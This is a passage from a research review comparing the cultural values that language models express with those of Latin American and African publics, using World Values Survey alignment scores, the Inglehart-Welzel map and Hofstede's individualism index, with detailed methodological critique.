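The most detailed Latin American figures come from *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025). The study compared eight models with all 66 countries and territories in wave 7 of the World Values Survey, using 144 questions. It excluded questions that a model could not sensibly answer, such as those about the past twelve months of the respondent's life. The models gave a percentage for each answer option, and the researchers scored these percentages using Wasserstein similarity.

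They prompted the models for percentages "based on your understanding of how humans may respond", so even when the prompt named no country, the models were predicting how people in general would answer. Durmus and colleagues had instead recorded the model's own choice of option.

The model with the most detailed results is DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company. Its six closest matches were the United States (0.897), Chile (0.895), Slovakia, Mongolia, Northern Ireland and Canada. The six weakest were China, Jordan, Bangladesh, Libya, Myanmar (0.788) and Egypt (0.786). The other models gave a similar pattern. Liu and colleagues print scores from all eight for ten countries, four of them Latin American:

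| Country | Average of eight models | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 0.881 | 0.905 | 0.894 |
| Uruguay | 0.863 | 0.889 | 0.864 |
| Argentina | 0.860 | 0.894 | 0.877 |
| Russia | 0.859 | 0.886 | 0.878 |
| Brazil | 0.854 | 0.883 | 0.866 |
| South Korea | 0.846 | 0.866 | 0.861 |
| Japan | 0.842 | 0.874 | 0.854 |
| Germany | 0.841 | 0.883 | 0.854 |
| China | 0.812 | 0.835 | 0.817 |
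| Vietnam | 0.809 | 0.811 | 0.816 |

Chile scored highest of the ten countries with every model. Uruguay and Argentina are too close to rank, since Uruguay scored higher with six models and Argentina with the other two, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. On average, all four Latin American countries scored higher than Germany, which is hard to explain by a simple tilt towards rich Western publics. The differences are small in absolute terms, but so is the usable range of the scale. Even a tiny version of the Chinese model Qwen, which can do very little, scored 0.74 with Germany.

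The paper gives no exact score for any sub-Saharan country. A chart in the conference version, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), plots Bolivia, Nigeria and Zimbabwe without printing their values. In the ranking for DeepSeek-R1, China had the highest score of the six weakest matches, at about 0.82, so Nigeria, Ethiopia, Kenya and Zimbabwe must all have scored at least that, and less than Chile's 0.895. The worst matches on this test were in Asia and North Africa.

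Bolivia, Guatemala and Nicaragua fall within the same limits, so the gap between Chile and any of them is at most about 0.08. Liu and colleagues, who count Guatemala, Mexico and Puerto Rico as part of North America, averaged the human answers across that region and checked whether DeepSeek-R1 matched each public better than the average did. The model did better than the average for Canada, about equally well for the United States, and worse for the other three. There is no comparable result for Bolivia or Nicaragua, so there is little evidence for a contrast between the south of the continent and its poorer countries.

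### Explanations for the close matches

The most directly supported explanation is that Chile's answers are close to the average of all the countries surveyed. Suppose 20, 50 and 80 per cent of people in three countries say yes to a question. A model that always gives the overall average, 50 per cent, scores 0.7 with the first and third countries and a perfect 1 with the second, even though it has learned nothing about any of them.

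Liu and colleagues tested for this by scoring the average human answers against each country as if they had come from a model. The average matched Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia better than DeepSeek-R1 did. The models also tended to score well on the same countries as the average. The researchers conclude that DeepSeek-R1 captures an average view across countries, with little sensitivity to individual ones. They had asked the models about humans in general, which may well have encouraged this.

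Chile appears to score well because it is typical of the surveyed countries, while Uruguay appears to score well because its answers have something in common with those of rich Western countries. The paper lists the countries where a model's score came within 0.02 of the human average's score, and those lists give a rough idea of how typical each country is. The human average must match Chile at 0.91 or better, but Uruguay at only 0.88 to 0.90. Uruguay is therefore less typical, yet GPT-4 matched it about as well as the human average did. The only other countries on GPT-4's list were Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United States, which fits Uruguay's place beside the United States in the Harvard study.

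The choice of scoring measure probably doesn't fully explain why South American countries score close to the models. They came out close under the Jensen–Shannon distance in the Anthropic study and under the Wasserstein similarity in this one. Liu and colleagues also recalculated their scores with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and for each model the two sets of scores had a correlation between 0.86 and 0.93. But *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026), which compared models with five countries, found only a weak correlation between the mean-squared distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure related to Jensen–Shannon. A lead as small as Uruguay's over Argentina could easily disappear under another measure.

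Liu and colleagues suggest that the models match the United States, Canada and Chile because there is so much English and Spanish text on the internet. Most of the evidence is against this explanation for Spanish. Mexico has by far the most Spanish speakers of any country, but DeepSeek-R1 matched it less closely than the regional average did. Mongolia and Slovakia, whose languages have few speakers, scored near the top, and China scored near the bottom even with Chinese models. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of text is not a sufficient guide. Qi and colleagues found no correlation between a country's number of internet users, a rough stand-in for its share of the training text, and how well GPT-3.5 Instruct matched it.

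Two other results count against a simple link between text and values. Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, tested models on the popular and social culture of Latin American countries. The models knew some of these countries better than others, and knew Spain's culture better than Latin America's, so Spanish text evidently does not teach a model equally about everyone who speaks the language. This study measured knowledge of a culture, however, rather than agreement with its people. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) looked at values directly and found that AceGPT, a model built for Arabic, was no closer to Arab publics than other models were. That result comes from one small model, which refused to answer one of the test's ten questions.

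Catholic heritage cannot explain the differences within the region, because Guatemala, Nicaragua and Bolivia share it with Chile. When Liu and colleagues grouped respondents by religion, DeepSeek-R1 fell short of the human average for most faiths, except for Jewish respondents. European settlement fits Uruguay and Argentina better, but Chile scored higher than both despite receiving far fewer European immigrants. None of these studies tested this explanation.

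National income is a better-supported explanation. Chile and Uruguay are among the richest countries in Latin America, and Bolivia, Guatemala and Nicaragua are among the poorest. Income was also the strongest predictor in the worldwide regression by Qi and colleagues, while schooling had no significant effect of its own. Internet freedom, a rating of how far people can get online and write without censorship, accounted for less than half of the income effect. Nobody has repeated the regression within Latin America, where twelve countries would give it little statistical power. The regression did not include the share of people living in towns, so the idea that Chile and Uruguay score well because most of their people live in cities remains untested.

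The choice of questions may also matter, though this hasn't been tested directly either. The questions in the Anthropic set are mostly about politics and foreign countries, and Chileans and Canadians may differ less on these than on religion. Liu and colleagues kept questions about God, heaven and hell, but dropped the items on which qualities children should learn, because respondents could choose up to five. More traditional publics tend to choose some of those qualities, including obedience and religious faith, more often. Neither team reports its Latin American scores separately by subject.

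## Religion, family and tradition on the cultural map

A score averaged over hundreds of questions can hide a wide gap on religion if the gap on other topics, such as foreign affairs, is narrow. The cultural map uses only ten survey items, several of them about religion, authority and sexual morality, and shows how far and in which direction a model differs from a population.

Inglehart and Welzel built it on the observation that certain answers go together. Where people say God is very important to them, they also tend to reject abortion and to be proud of their nation. The vertical axis runs from traditional values at the bottom to secular ones at the top. The horizontal axis runs from survival values on the left, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values on the right, such as tolerance and political participation. Institute for Futures Studies' *Inglehart’s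 values*, a guide from a Swedish research institute, assigns five items to each axis:

| Item | Axis | Answer that moves a public up or to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of God, 1 to 10 | Vertical | Not important |
| Whether abortion is justifiable, 1 to 10 | Vertical | Justifiable |
| National pride | Vertical | Not proud |
| More respect for authority in future | Vertical | A bad thing |
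| Qualities children should learn | Vertical | Independence and determination, rather than obedience and religious faith |
| Happiness | Horizontal | Very happy |
| Signing a petition | Horizontal | Have done it |
| Whether homosexuality is justifiable, 1 to 10 | Horizontal | Justifiable |
| Trust | Horizontal | Most people can be trusted |
| Two most important national goals | Horizontal | More say in government and free speech, rather than order and stable prices |

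Attitudes toward abortion and homosexuality affect different axes, so a public that rejects abortion but accepts homosexuality moves down and to the right on the map. This pattern matters a good deal for Latin America.

The calculation starts from individual respondents. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, which the journal *PNAS Nexus* published in 2024, repeated it with 393,536 interviews from the World Values Survey and its European sister survey. They first standardised each answer, expressing it as a number of standard deviations above or below the overall average. They then ran a principal components analysis, kept the first two axes and rotated them so that each item counts mainly towards one. Finally, the team rescaled the two scores to the units of the published map,

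x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01,

and averaged them within each country. The two axes capture 39 per cent of the variation between individuals. By Inglehart and Welzel's own calculation they capture more than 70 per cent of the variation between countries, so the map separates nations much better than it separates people.

### Where the two regions lie

Sub-Saharan populations lie towards the lower left of the map, where values are traditional and concerned with survival. World Values Survey's *The Inglehart-Welzel World Cultural Map (2020)* (2020) groups them with North Africa and the Middle East in a zone labelled "African-Islamic", which includes Ghana, Nigeria, Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Zambia, Uganda and Rwanda. Most Latin American populations are also in the traditional half, but further right.

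The 2023 version keeps this general arrangement, but Latin America's lean towards self-expression is relative. According to the Why Evolution Is True blog post *More biases of AI models* (2026), which reproduces a similar chart from The Economist, most Latin American, African and Islamic countries fall in the chart's lower left quarter. Uruguay is nearer to the secular, self-expression corner than most of its neighbours.

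Many of the African positions on the 2023 map, which covers 111 societies, are based on old survey data. The mapmakers used earlier waves for some countries that had no recent survey, according to *New World Values Survey* (2023), a press release from Welzel's university, Leuphana University Lüneburg. Ghana, Uganda and Rwanda, for example, did not take part in wave 7.

### Five versions of GPT

Tao and colleagues gave the ten items to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. The prompt told the model to answer as "an average human being", and nine variants used near-synonyms such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen". The team averaged each model's positions across the prompts, except for GPT-3, which OpenAI withdrew before they could try the variants. They then measured the straight-line distance on the map between each model and each of 107 countries and territories.

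On the cultural map, GPT-4o was closest to Finland (a distance of 0.20), Andorra (0.21) and the Netherlands, and farthest from Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). These distances imply that Finland and Ghana are at least 3.75 apart. GPT-3.5 Turbo was 0.24 from Sweden and 4.99 from Ghana. GPT-4 was closest to Australia, at 0.86.

Uruguay was about 1.57 from GPT-4o, closer than the average country, at 2.42, but nearly eight times as far away as Finland. Uruguay's closeness to the models in the broader comparisons therefore only partly extends to religion and tradition. Some of the distance may reflect older views, because Tao and colleagues averaged each country's surveys since 2005, and Uruguay's were from 2006, 2011 and 2022.

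All five models leaned towards self-expression by similar amounts. They differed more on the traditional-secular axis, where GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were more secular and GPT-4 Turbo was more traditional, with no trend over time. A model can therefore move closer to Latin America by becoming more traditional, yet remain far from Ghana on the self-expression axis.

Tao and colleagues then added a country prompt, telling the model that it had been born in a given country and lived there.

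| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries that came closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The share of countries the prompt helped is a poor guide to how much it helped, since GPT-3 has one of the highest shares and the smallest average gain. With GPT-4o, Jordan was among the countries that gained most, with its distance falling from 4.10 to 0.36, while Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43. The prompt works best for publics unlike the model's default, and can push the model away from publics it already resembles. Even with the country named, GPT-4o's answers were on average as far from that country's public as its default answers were from Uruguay's.

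*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, a replication with twelve models, found the same lean towards self-expression in all ten models that answered enough items to be placed. Their vertical positions again varied widely. GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B, a small French model, were well into the traditional half, while two small versions of Qwen were high in the secular half. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much closer to the centre than GPT-4o, with a horizontal score of 1.28 compared with 3.66. These positions are rough because they move noticeably when the tone of the prompt changes.

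### The Economist's 25 models

In June 2026 The Economist gave the survey to 25 models from American, Chinese and European developers. Most fell in the secular, self-expression quarter of the map. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were further into that quarter than Sweden, according to *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti*, an account of the test in the Italian newspaper Il Post. None of the 25 models reflected the values of Latin American or African publics.

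A position beyond Sweden's is less extreme than it sounds. Sweden's position is an average over people who disagree, whereas a model typically gives the same or nearly the same answer each time. If a model always rates homosexuality 10 out of 10, a country can match it only if every respondent does the same. Many individual Swedes would also be further out than the Swedish average.

Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was an exception among the current models. It scored high on self-expression but, according to Why Evolution Is True's reading of the chart, was more traditional than nearly all countries on the vertical axis. Tunguz (2026), an investor's blog post on the same chart, also describes Grok as traditional and distinct from the other models. This does not make Grok similar to Nigerians or Guatemalans. On questions from an American voter survey, The Economist found the Grok models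 as socially liberal as the others, though more centrist on the economy. A model can score as traditional while giving liberal answers on social policy because the vertical axis also includes national pride, respect for authority and religion.

Talkie was the only model outside the self-expression half of the map. Its developers trained it only on text published before 1931, and it answered that God is extremely important and that it was very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain. This is good evidence that training text affects a model's position on the map. But Talkie was still less traditional than the Latin American and African publics, which suggests that old English-language books poorly represent what religious people in Lagos or Guatemala City think today.

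However, training text cannot be the whole explanation. Tunguz notes that DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the same Chinese company, were at opposite ends of the models' range on the vertical axis, while R1 was in almost the same position as GPT-4o. As in the earlier GPT test, the models differ most from one another on tradition.

Models don't necessarily match the values of the country where they were made, either. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reported on a 2026 comparison of five model families, four of them American, whose answers were closer to Canadian values than to those of the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since The Economist's test, and its chart doesn't show where those would fall.

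### What models estimate when the country is named

The newer models do much better when asked what a population thinks. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus to estimate how adults in 40 countries would answer the ten items. They scored the estimates on a simpler version of the map that weights the items equally and uses smaller units, so the distances cannot be compared with those of Tao and colleagues. The average country is 0.40 from the centre of this map.

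When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' estimates were on average between 0.49 and 0.62 away from the surveyed positions. Naming the country reduced the average distance to between 0.15 and 0.24. Brazil was the second most accurately placed of the 40 countries, and GPT-5.5's estimate for it was off by only 0.014. Three of the four models still placed countries too far towards self-expression, though by modest amounts.

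For every model, Uruguay and Argentina were among the five countries whose names changed the estimates least. Replacing unspecified adults with adults in Uruguay moved Gemini's estimate by only 0.05. The models' estimates for people in general are therefore close to their estimates for Uruguayans. This may help explain why Uruguay and Argentina scored well when Liu and colleagues asked models how humans in general would respond.

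Nigeria and Zimbabwe were the only sub-Saharan countries in the study, and neither was among the five best or five worst placed. Zimbabwe's public moved a long way on the map between 2001 and 2012, then turned back by 2020. When Daryani and colleagues named the survey years, the models reproduced only 15 to 25 per cent of that movement. The models seem to represent the country reasonably well in general but capture little of how its values changed.

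### Homosexuality and abortion

The widest published gap between models' default answers and the views of African publics is on homosexuality. In the twelve-model replication, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini rated it 10 out of 10 for every prompt wording, and Mistral-7B did so whenever it gave a valid answer. The average rating was 3.58 among the respondents Daryani and colleagues pooled from two decades of surveys.

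Pew's surveys ask whether society should accept homosexuality. In 2019, 7 per cent of Nigerians and 14 per cent of Kenyans said it should, compared with 67 per cent of Brazilians, 69 per cent of Mexicans and 72 per cent of Americans. In Ethiopia, 97 per cent said in 2007 that it should not. In Uruguay, 62 per cent supported same-sex marriage in Pew's 2013–14 survey of religion in Latin America. A model that always answers 10 is on the same side as most Brazilians, Mexicans and Uruguayans, but its answers don't reflect the large minorities who disagree. It is on the opposite side from the great majority of people in Nigeria, Kenya and Ethiopia.

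Opinion on abortion divides the countries differently. In a 2013 Pew survey, about eight in ten people in Nigeria, Kenya and Brazil called abortion morally unacceptable. More than eight in ten Nigerians and Kenyans also called homosexuality morally unacceptable, but only about four in ten Brazilians did. Brazilians were thus close to the African publics on abortion, which belongs to the vertical axis, and far from them on homosexuality, which belongs to the horizontal axis. Uruguay was again an exception. In the 2013–14 survey, a narrow majority there favoured legal abortion in most or all cases, while majorities in Brazil and Mexico wanted it to be illegal.

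GPT-4o-mini also gave the same answer on abortion under every wording, while GPT-4o's answer varied. Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, refused to answer the questions on abortion and homosexuality under all 30 wordings, so it could not be placed on the map. Such refusals remove a model from the comparison on the items that separate countries most. They also make the remaining models unrepresentative, because the more cautious models drop out.

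### God and the upbringing of children

In Pew surveys between 2013 and 2015, nearly all Ethiopians and more than eight in ten Nigerians and Kenyans said religion was very important in their lives. So did about seven in ten Brazilians, but fewer than half of Mexicans and fewer than a third of Uruguayans. A model with secular values would therefore match Uruguay far better than Brazil, and "Latin America" is too broad a category to be useful on this subject.

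For the items other than homosexuality, the published figures are better evidence of what models expect of people than of the models' own default answers. Daryani and colleagues list the models' average estimate for each item beside the survey respondents' average. The last column below shows the difference divided by the standard deviation of the human answers, so that items with different scales can be compared.

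| Item | Survey respondents | Models' estimates | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion justifiable (1–10) | 3.23 | 4.14 | 0.32 |
| Signing a petition (1 = have done, 3 = never would) | 2.20 | 1.94 | 0.32 |
| Children should learn independence | 50% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Homosexuality justifiable (1–10) | 3.58 | 4.32 | 0.23 |
| Children should learn religious faith | 41% | 31% | 0.20 |
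| Importance of God (1–10) | 7.67 | 7.25 | 0.14 |
| Children should learn obedience | 38% | 31% | 0.14 |
| More respect for authority (1 = good, 3 = bad) | 1.55 | 1.48 | 0.10 |
| Most people can be trusted | 28% | 30% | 0.04 |
| National pride (1 = very proud, 4 = not at all) | 1.55 | 1.53 | 0.03 |

The models' predictions overstated how liberal people are about abortion and homosexuality, and somewhat understated how religious they are. The predictions for trust and national pride were almost exactly right. These figures are averages over many countries, and the two columns may weight the countries differently, so the smallest gaps are not meaningful. An average can also be accurate because errors in opposite directions, for example for Nigeria and Uruguay, cancel out.

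The estimate for homosexuality was 4.32, while the default answer was 10. Although these figures come from different models, they suggest that the gap in default answers is not mainly due to ignorance, since models can predict that much of the world disapproves of homosexuality.

The models underestimated how many people would choose obedience and religious faith as qualities for children, but they underestimated independence by even more, so these errors are not clear evidence of a secular tilt. Across the four qualities that count on the map, the models' estimates imply fewer choices than respondents made. The error on obedience may therefore reflect how models handle a question with several choices as much as how they represent family life.

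### Women's work, having children and what ten items leave out

The World Values Survey also asks whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce, and whether having children is a duty towards society. Neither question is part of the map, so Tao and colleagues and Daryani and colleagues did not ask their models either one. The jobs question is in the wider questionnaire that The Economist used. Il Post reports that the models were often more secular and more supportive of civil rights than the average respondent in any surveyed country, but it does not give any model's answer to the jobs question. The evidence on African publics' views of women's work is indirect and comes from the dilemmas in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, some of which dealt with gender roles.

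World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the announcement of the current version, says the horizontal axis shows how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives. But none of the axis's five items mentions kin, so Kenyans' strong support for a duty to care for an ill parent does not affect Kenya's position. The full questionnaire may or may not measure communal values better.

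Some of the items that determine a position on the map are awkward to put to a model because, as Johnson points out, parts of the survey concern respondents' experience more than their values. Happiness and signing petitions are two of the five items on the horizontal axis, where the models' lean is most consistent. A Zimbabwean who has never signed a petition may live where doing so is risky or pointless, while a model that answers "have done" has no experience to report. National pride is similarly awkward because a model has no nationality, and Daryani and colleagues left that item out when their prompt named no country.

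The map can also place different sets of answers close together. A population can fall in the middle of the horizontal axis by being happy and tolerant but distrustful, or by being moderate on everything. A model placed beside Brazil might therefore share few of Brazilians' opinions.

In the 2023 announcement, the mapmakers describe the drift towards the upper right, which they link to prosperity and education, as an "emancipatory moral progression". On that view, a model near Finland is ahead of the Ghanaian public as well as far from it. That is a judgement about whose values are better, which the ten answers cannot establish.

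## Hofstede's individualism index applied to models

Geert Hofstede intended his individualism index to cover the obligations to kin that the cultural map leaves out. A low score describes a society in which people belong from birth to close groups, often extended families, that protect them in exchange for loyalty. But the current version of the index, like the IBM surveys it grew out of, relies on questions about jobs.

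Individualism is one of six dimensions in that version, the Values Survey Module 2013. The others are power distance (how far people accept unequal power), masculinity (competition and material success, as opposed to modesty and care), uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. The questionnaire has 24 questions on values, four for each dimension, and six more about the respondent.

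### From four answers to an index

Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) has respondents imagine an ideal job and rate ten features of it from 1, "of utmost importance", to 5, "of very little or no importance". Four of these features make up the individualism index: time for personal or home life (item 1), security of employment (item 4), interesting work (item 6) and a job that family and friends respect (item 9). Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, reproduce the formula from the manual:

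IDV = 35 × (m04 − m01) + 35 × (m09 − m06) + C

Here m01 is a sample's average answer to item 1, the other m terms are averages for their own items, and C is a constant. A rating of 1 means most important, so a high average means people care little about the item. The index therefore rises when people value free time over security, and interesting work over a respected job.

Suppose researchers survey nurses in two countries and get these averages, all of them invented:

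| Item | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Time for personal or home life | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 4. Security of employment | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 6. Interesting work | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 9. A job that family and friends respect | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Country A scores 35 × 0.3 + 35 × 0.9 = 42, plus C. Country B scores 35 × (−0.4) + 35 × (−0.1) = −17.5, plus C. The gap is 59.5 points whatever C is. Researchers choose C, usually to bring all their scores between 0 and 100 or to align them with Hofstede's older data, so A's score has no fixed meaning on its own.

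Now suppose the researchers in country B had surveyed students, who worry less about job security and give it an average of 2.4, with the other answers unchanged. B's score would rise to 10.5, and the apparent cultural difference would shrink by almost half, to 31.5, although neither country had changed. The manual therefore allows comparisons only between matched samples, which are groups of different nationalities that are alike in age, sex, education and occupation.

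Hofstede (2013), in *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies*, complained about researchers who ignored this rule. Two of them had given an earlier version of the questionnaire to 329 Arab students at a university in Sharjah and were surprised that the scores differed from those he had published for Arab IBM staff. Hofstede replied that the two groups were not comparable. He wrote that new samples usually reproduce the differences between countries, but no one should expect them to reproduce the published scores.

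### The African and Latin American scores

Hofstede's original scores met his own standard, because he compared IBM staff in the same seven occupational categories across 40 national subsidiaries. But some places had very few staff to compare. The Arab region had 79 respondents in the first round and 62 in the second, spread over seven countries from Libya to the United Arab Emirates. These national samples were too small to report, so he left them out of his 1980 book and later merged them into one region. "East Africa" and "West Africa" are merged regions of the same kind.

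The older scores still circulate widely. AFS-USA's *Hofstede's Dimension Values Around the World*, a sheet from an exchange organisation, includes these:

| Country or region | Individualism, older score |
|---|---|
| Australia | 90 |
| Netherlands | 80 |
| South Africa | 65 |
| Argentina | 46 |
| Brazil | 38 |
| Mexico | 30 |
| East Africa | 27 |
| Chile | 23 |
| Peru | 16 |
| Colombia | 13 |
| Ecuador | 8 |

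East Africa scored 27 on Hofstede's individualism index and West Africa scored 20. East Africa therefore counts as slightly more individualist than Chile, which scored 23, and much more so than Ecuador. A model with a score of 90 would be slightly closer to East Africa (63 points away) than to Chile (67 points), whereas Chile appeared to be the closer match on World Values Survey questions. The South African score needs particular caution because IBM's staff there under apartheid can hardly have represented the country's black majority.

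These scores are no longer official. According to The Culture Factor Group's *Frequently asked questions*, the company replaced the individualism scores in 2023 with results from a survey it ran with the media agency Mediacom in 2015 and 2016. In *A revision of Hofstede's individualism-collectivism dimension*, Minkov and colleagues (2017) built the new index from the answers of 52,974 people in 56 countries, using large probability samples instead of one firm's employees. Later work extended the index to 102 countries.

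The new scores differ considerably from the ones they replaced. Across 37 countries, the two sets correlate at 0.74, according to the supplementary materials for *Individualism-Collectivism*, so the old scores account for only a little over half of the variation in the new ones. The new scores correlate at 0.90 with measures of individualism based on the World Values Survey, compared with 0.70 for the old. A model study that uses the new scores is therefore a less independent check on World Values Survey results than it might seem. Other researchers have related national individualism scores to how accurately models simulate a country's respondents, and their results also depend on which set of scores they used.

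Neither set of scores comes from the 2013 questionnaire that researchers give to models. In *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, Gerlach and Eriksson (2021) put its individualism questions to people in 57 countries, most of them students. Across 51 countries, the resulting scores correlated at only 0.23 with the official scores of the time. The four items also barely varied together, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.04 when the usual minimum is 0.70. The samples probably don't explain these results, since they reproduced national differences on another values measure from the World Values Survey reasonably well.

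This is a serious problem for the model studies, because even a Kenyan or Colombian sample that answered the 2013 questions honestly might score far from its country's published score. A model whose score is far from the published one therefore does not necessarily misrepresent the country. Many psychologists also doubt that any single scale can measure individualism.

### Early tests of ChatGPT and GPT-4

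The first studies to put the questionnaire to chat models date from 2023 and used models their developers have since replaced. In *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT on the United States, China, Germany, Japan and Spain, but no African or Latin American country. They rewrote the questions to ask about "an average American" or "an average Chinese" and averaged the ratings when ChatGPT gave more than one.

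For the average American, ChatGPT rated time, security and a respected job 2 and interesting work 1, which gives an index of 35 with C set to zero. For the average Chinese person its ratings were 1.5 for time, 1 for security, 1 for interesting work and 3 for a respected job:

35 × (1 − 1.5) + 35 × (3 − 1) = 52.5

ChatGPT's answers for an average Chinese person scored as more individualist than its answers for an American, the reverse of Hofstede's ranking. But when the researchers replaced "For an average Chinese" with "In the Chinese culture setting", still in English, the Chinese score fell to −35. The rating for a respected job moved from 3 to 1, which alone lowers the score by 70 points.

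The formula magnifies small changes like this. Each one-step change in the average answer to a question moves the index by 35 points, nearly the gap between Argentina and Ecuador. A model that gives one answer per question can move a whole step because of a change in wording, while hundreds of people in a human sample would have to change their answers to move the average that far.

Cao and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT matched American culture best. They ranked its scores on the six dimensions for each country and correlated the ranking with Hofstede's. For the United States, the correlation was 0.70 with the first wording and 0.41 with the second. With only six scores to rank, neither figure is statistically significant. The ranking is also partly arbitrary, because the researchers set each dimension's constant to zero, and different constants could have put the six scores in a different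 order.

Masoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) followed Hofstede's rules more closely in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*. They didn't have his constants, so they checked only whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 put the United States, China and the Arab countries in the right order on each dimension, since the constants don't affect the order. Each model answered the 24 questions five times, either in English, Chinese and Arabic with no country named, or in English as a person from each place.

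Their measure of agreement, Kendall's tau, runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. On individualism, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored 0.82 when the language was the only cue. Three places form only three pairs, so a model scores 0.82 by ordering two pairs correctly and tying on the third. When the prompt named the place, GPT-4 fell to 0.33 and Llama 2 scored −0.33. No model averaged above 0.11 across all six dimensions. GPT-4 put the United States in the wrong position on every dimension and China on a third of them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models know American culture best.

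Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?*, asked five models for advice on situations involving Hofstede's dimensions instead of giving them the questionnaire. They used personas from 36 countries or wrote the request in a language associated with one country. This is closer to how people use chatbots, and it avoids asking a model about its ideal job. According to *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), by Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, the advice varied with country and language, but the variation mostly did not follow the human scores. The only significant correlations were for GPT-4o on individualism, and only in languages with plenty of training text. All five models favoured long-term orientation, which a simple bias towards American values would not produce, since East Asian countries score high on it and the United States and many other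 Western countries score moderately or low.

### Newer models, and a test in Yoruba

Luther and Brown gave the questionnaire to six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and compared the results with scores for the United States and China. They added up the gaps on all six dimensions and called a total of 90 or less a strong match. With English prompts that named no country, GPT-5 was 76.75 points from the United States and DeepSeek-V3 was 68.5. Both DeepSeek models stayed closer to the United States than to China even when prompted in Chinese to answer from a Chinese point of view.

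The constant is a problem here too, because Luther and Brown chose it to centre the range of their calculated scores on 50. Adding one model with extreme answers would have moved the centre and changed every other model's distance from the United States. *CulturePark* (2024), which trained models on simulated conversations between people of different cultures, chose constants that tied the models' answers to Hofstede's old data and then measured how far the answers were from those data, so some of the measured closeness comes from the adjustment.

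None of this covers Latin America or sub-Saharan Africa. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) covered eight models but only China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) covered 20 countries and 20 languages but favoured languages spoken mainly in one country, which works badly for Spanish because some twenty countries share it. Translations are another obstacle, because the list on Geert Hofstede BV's *VSM 2013* page includes versions for Brazil and El Salvador but none in a sub-Saharan African language.

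Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked ten models 63 questions, drawn from Hofstede's survey and the World Values Survey, in 11 languages. Whatever the prompt, the answers leaned towards those of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. The models also gave fairly neutral answers on most topics, which affects the individualism index. If a model rates all four job features the same, both differences are zero and its score is C, the number the researcher picked.

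Dawson, Mosunmola and colleagues (2024) tested models on Yoruba, a West African language, in *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Yoruba, Malayalam, and English*. They found too little Hofstede data on Yoruba speakers, so they collected their own through a 23-question online form, which 90 people answered. GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemma 7B answered about 500 machine-translated, two-option questions per dimension. The researchers concluded that the models captured English-speaking culture well and Yoruba culture poorly. The models may well have done badly, but they were asked different questions than the people were, and faulty translation could account for some of the gap.

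### Why a model is not a matched sample

Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module* page rules out using the questionnaire on individuals or on a single group without a matched group for comparison. A model's default answers break both rules. A model has no age, sex or occupation to match with those of IBM technicians or Kenyan students, and it has never needed the job security that the questionnaire asks about.

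Luther and Brown collected 20 sets of answers per condition to meet the manual's minimum, and set the models' randomness high to imitate the variety of a population. That variety does not come from differences between people, and neither does the variety in the Harvard study's 1,000 GPT answers. More runs give a more precise average for that model and prompt, but they don't show how a group of people would answer.

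Researchers can still make a matched comparison by giving one model two prompts that differ only in the country named. The index's constant then cancels out, and they can check whether the gap between the model's "Nigerian" and "American" answers resembles the gap between matched samples of Nigerians and Americans. This tests how the model portrays each country, but doesn't show where its default values fall on the index. It also requires separate human data for each country. Under the old regional scores, a model that correctly distinguished Kenyans from Ethiopians would be marked wrong, because Hofstede gave both the same score of 27.

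## Questions put in Swahili, Amharic, Hausa and Shona

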